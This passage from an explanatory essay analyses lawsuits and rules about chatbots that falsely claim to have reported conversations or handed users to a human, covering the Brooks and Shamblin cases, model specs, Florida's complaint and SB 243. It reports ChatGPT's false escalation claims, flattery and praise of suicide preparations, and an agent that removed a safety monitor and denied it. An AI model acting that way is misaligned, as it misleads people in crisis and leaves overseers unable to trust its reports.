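But explicit instructions from OpenAI, the developer or the user can override the honesty rule, which OpenAI classes as "user level". In one of the document's examples, a bot properly follows a business's instruction to deflect questions about which model it runs on. The honesty rule alone wouldn't stop a business from telling its bot to promise help from a human when none is available, although OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

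Another instruction requires the model to stop and "proactively escalate to a human" if it ever takes an action that breaks the chain of command, the ranking of whose instructions come first. This is sensible for an agent with a supervisor but odd in an ordinary chat, where the only human available is the user. A model trained to value escalation but given no way to escalate might be more inclined to claim that it had.

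OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and arranged it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about what it does includes being truthful about whether it has filed a report. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take "more consequential actions in the world" and need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

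In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. A new section requires the model to make its actions understandable to the people overseeing it and to flag any sign that oversight has failed. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to user level. Mowshowitz regretted this move but noted one view that it changes little in practice.

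One new passage relevant to outward referrals allows the model to point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email and to help them reflect, without deciding for them. In May 2025, ChatGPT was preparing the attachments for Brooks's letters to security agencies. Under this passage, it would have asked him what he would think of the letters in a month.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules. It says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made, as a conscientious professional would be. It also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even if the business using it wants it to. That would prohibit Claude from continuing to pose as a human after a false handover once a user asked whether it was an AI. These standards apply to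 sincere statements and not to lines in a story the user has set up. This is reasonable, but the model has to judge when the user no longer means the conversation as fiction.

It is uncertain how much difference the documents make. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the rules as a target, not a description of current behavior. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That agent denied something it had used its tools to do, whereas ChatGPT told Brooks it had escalated the conversation when it had not. A check against the log would have caught both falsehoods.

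### The false handover in the Shamblin suit

Shamblin's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists nine causes of action. The parents' lawyers include the false handover in their claim that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide, arguing that the company designed ChatGPT to present a "handoff to a human" that connected Shamblin to nobody and left him talking to the chatbot.

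"Deliberately" will be hard to prove. A promise of human help is not in itself encouragement to die, and an engineer who wrote such a message probably meant it to keep someone alive. The messages that praised Shamblin's preparations support the lawyers' claim better.

The false handover seems more useful to their claim of defective design. California courts can find a product defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and anyone who reads that a human is taking over would expect that to happen. Courts can also ask whether a design's risks outweighed its benefits, given the alternatives. The lawyers' alternatives include "robust crisis escalation" and a chatbot that ends conversations about self-harm. If OpenAI's own software produced the message, that would help them show that the company had thought of escalation but built only the message announcing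 it.

The family's claim under California's unfair competition law is instead that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence, according to McGuireWoods. The family's lawyers also accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter to support a negligence claim. Tech Justice Law, part of the legal team, says the parents are the first plaintiffs to do so.

The case is now part of coordinated proceeding number 5431 in San Francisco Superior Court. California uses these proceedings to put similar suits from different counties before one judge, who handles their shared questions about evidence and law. The cases remain separate, and coordination does not decide who is right. Tech Justice Law says the case joined the proceeding on 3 February 2026, but its update names another client, Hannah, and was apparently copied from her page.

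One of the shared questions should be whether the message came from the model or from separate safety software. The plaintiffs can ask for OpenAI's records, which would show its source.

OpenAI has responded publicly to Shamblin's parents by expressing sympathy and describing later improvements. It gave a fuller defence in the related case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting chats selectively and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, in which users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. The argument about selective quotation would be weaker in Shamblin's case, because the suit includes the transcript of his last conversation. So would the argument about crisis referrals, because only one of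 ChatGPT's five promises to bring in a human came with a hotline number.

### What Brooks pleads

Brooks's lawyers include the chatbot's false claims of escalation among the facts alleged in a suit over a defective product, negligence and unfair business practices, but they don't base a separate legal claim on them.

The chatbot's false claims to have filed reports both help and hurt his case. They are perhaps the plainest falsehoods in it, since people can see they were untrue without understanding mathematics. But his lawyers also argue that OpenAI knew about his condition, and a report that never reached the company is poor evidence of that. Doe's lawyers don't have this problem, because the report in her case was real and OpenAI acknowledged it.

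A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law also generally has to have lost money or property because of the deception. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT told Brooks he would need the paid version to develop his theory, and he upgraded at once. He paid before the false reports, so they can't have caused the payment, but the chatbot's flattery might have.

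### Florida, the attorneys general and California

Florida filed that complaint on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and Altman personally. It relies largely on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which lets a court fine a company up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. An act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to their detriment.

ChatGPT's status report to Brooks looks like a good example, because it was a false statement about a service, made to a customer who had asked a direct question. Florida spends five paragraphs on Brooks's story but doesn't mention the report. The deceptions the state lists concern ChatGPT's safety, its ability to carry out complex tasks, its imitation of human feelings, its safety testing and the lack of warnings. A false report could fit under the ability to carry out complex tasks or the imitation of human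 feelings, but the state does not make that argument there.

The Florida Attorney General's complaint does include a promise of escalation, taken from a separate suit over Joshua Enneking's suicide in 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT said it would escalate his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, "and then it didn't". This was a claim about what the company would do, not about something it had already done. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT told a suicidal user about a policy that the company did not have. Florida cites the episode as an example of danger rather than deception.

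In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Character.AI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, clear warnings, independent audits, and notices to users who had received harmful outputs of this kind. None of the demands is specific to false claims of reports or handovers, but the last would have helped Brooks, because OpenAI would have had to write to him first. The attorneys general threatened enforcement, but their letter creates no new legal duty.

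California's SB 243, a law in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made.

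Most commentary treats SB 243 as a law about crisis protocols, and nothing in it would have stopped ChatGPT from telling Brooks that his case was in a queue. But the law may also cover false handovers, in which a chatbot claims that a person has taken over the conversation. It requires a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. An operator whose chatbot announces a false handover without that notice may therefore be breaking the law, and an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This reading is untested, and the law took effect too late for Shamblin, who had died five months earlier.

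The annual count also has a weakness, because a message that gave a hotline number and falsely promised to bring in a human would count as a referral, and the regulator would not learn about the false promise.

| Legal step | False reports | False handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Shamblin suit | Not the issue | Part of the claim that OpenAI encouraged suicide |
| Brooks suit | Pleaded as facts, with no separate claim | Not the issue |
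| Florida's complaint | Not among the listed deceptions; the general law could cover them | The same |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general | Only through general demands about harmful outputs | The same |
| SB 243 | Not covered | Arguably covered by the duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial |

### Whose statement is it?

These cases all raise the unsettled question of how to treat a chatbot's claims. When ChatGPT tells a user that staff will review the conversation, the claim could be a statement by OpenAI, a fault in a product, or the output of a machine that users have been warned not to trust.

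A Canadian case supports the first view. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt a few hundred dollars. Like Moffatt, Brooks asked a company's chatbot about the company's own procedures. But Moffatt relied on the answer when he bought a ticket, whereas Brooks doubted his and wrote to OpenAI himself. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, including those in California.

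The second view avoids the question of who is speaking. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, and not the ideas or expressions in it. A false handover is hard to classify under that distinction. OpenAI could call it expression because it is a sentence, but it is also a safety feature that didn't work. A court would probably have little trouble calling a fire alarm defective if it displayed "help is coming" but alerted no one.

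For the third view, the leading case is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for three reasons:

- **No reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact.** ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong, and it had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document. Riehl had access to the real complaint, soon established that the summary was false, and published nothing.
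- **Walters had not shown fault.** OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.
- **He had suffered no damage,** as he admitted.

OpenAI could use the first reason against Brooks. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, and by late May 2025 Brooks was well aware that it could be wrong.

Riehl could check the chatbot's claims by reading the lawsuit, but Brooks could not look inside OpenAI's review queue. When he followed the warning's advice and asked for evidence, the chatbot gave him more false statements. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as "really sympathetic to someone feeling confused or led astray by the model". Even Adler had to ask OpenAI whether the reports were real, so it is hard to argue that a reasonable customer should have known. OpenAI knew which tools its chatbot had, so a general warning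 about errors is a much weaker excuse for a mistake about the company's own complaints procedure than for one about a stranger's lawsuit.

*Walters* is also a trial court's decision about defamation, which, unlike product liability, depends on how a reader understands a statement about somebody else. Shamblin realised on 4 July that the handover was not real, and OpenAI could argue that he had no reason to believe it three weeks later. But OpenAI would then have to defend a crisis message by saying that the person in crisis should have known to ignore it.

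The third reason in *Walters* is the more serious obstacle for Brooks, because he can prove that the reports were false but has little evidence that they caused him any loss. A regulator is better placed because it can usually seek penalties for statements likely to mislead the public without proving what each user lost. Florida's law sets fines per violation, so the state would need to know how many of its residents received a false report, and it could get that number only from OpenAI's logs.
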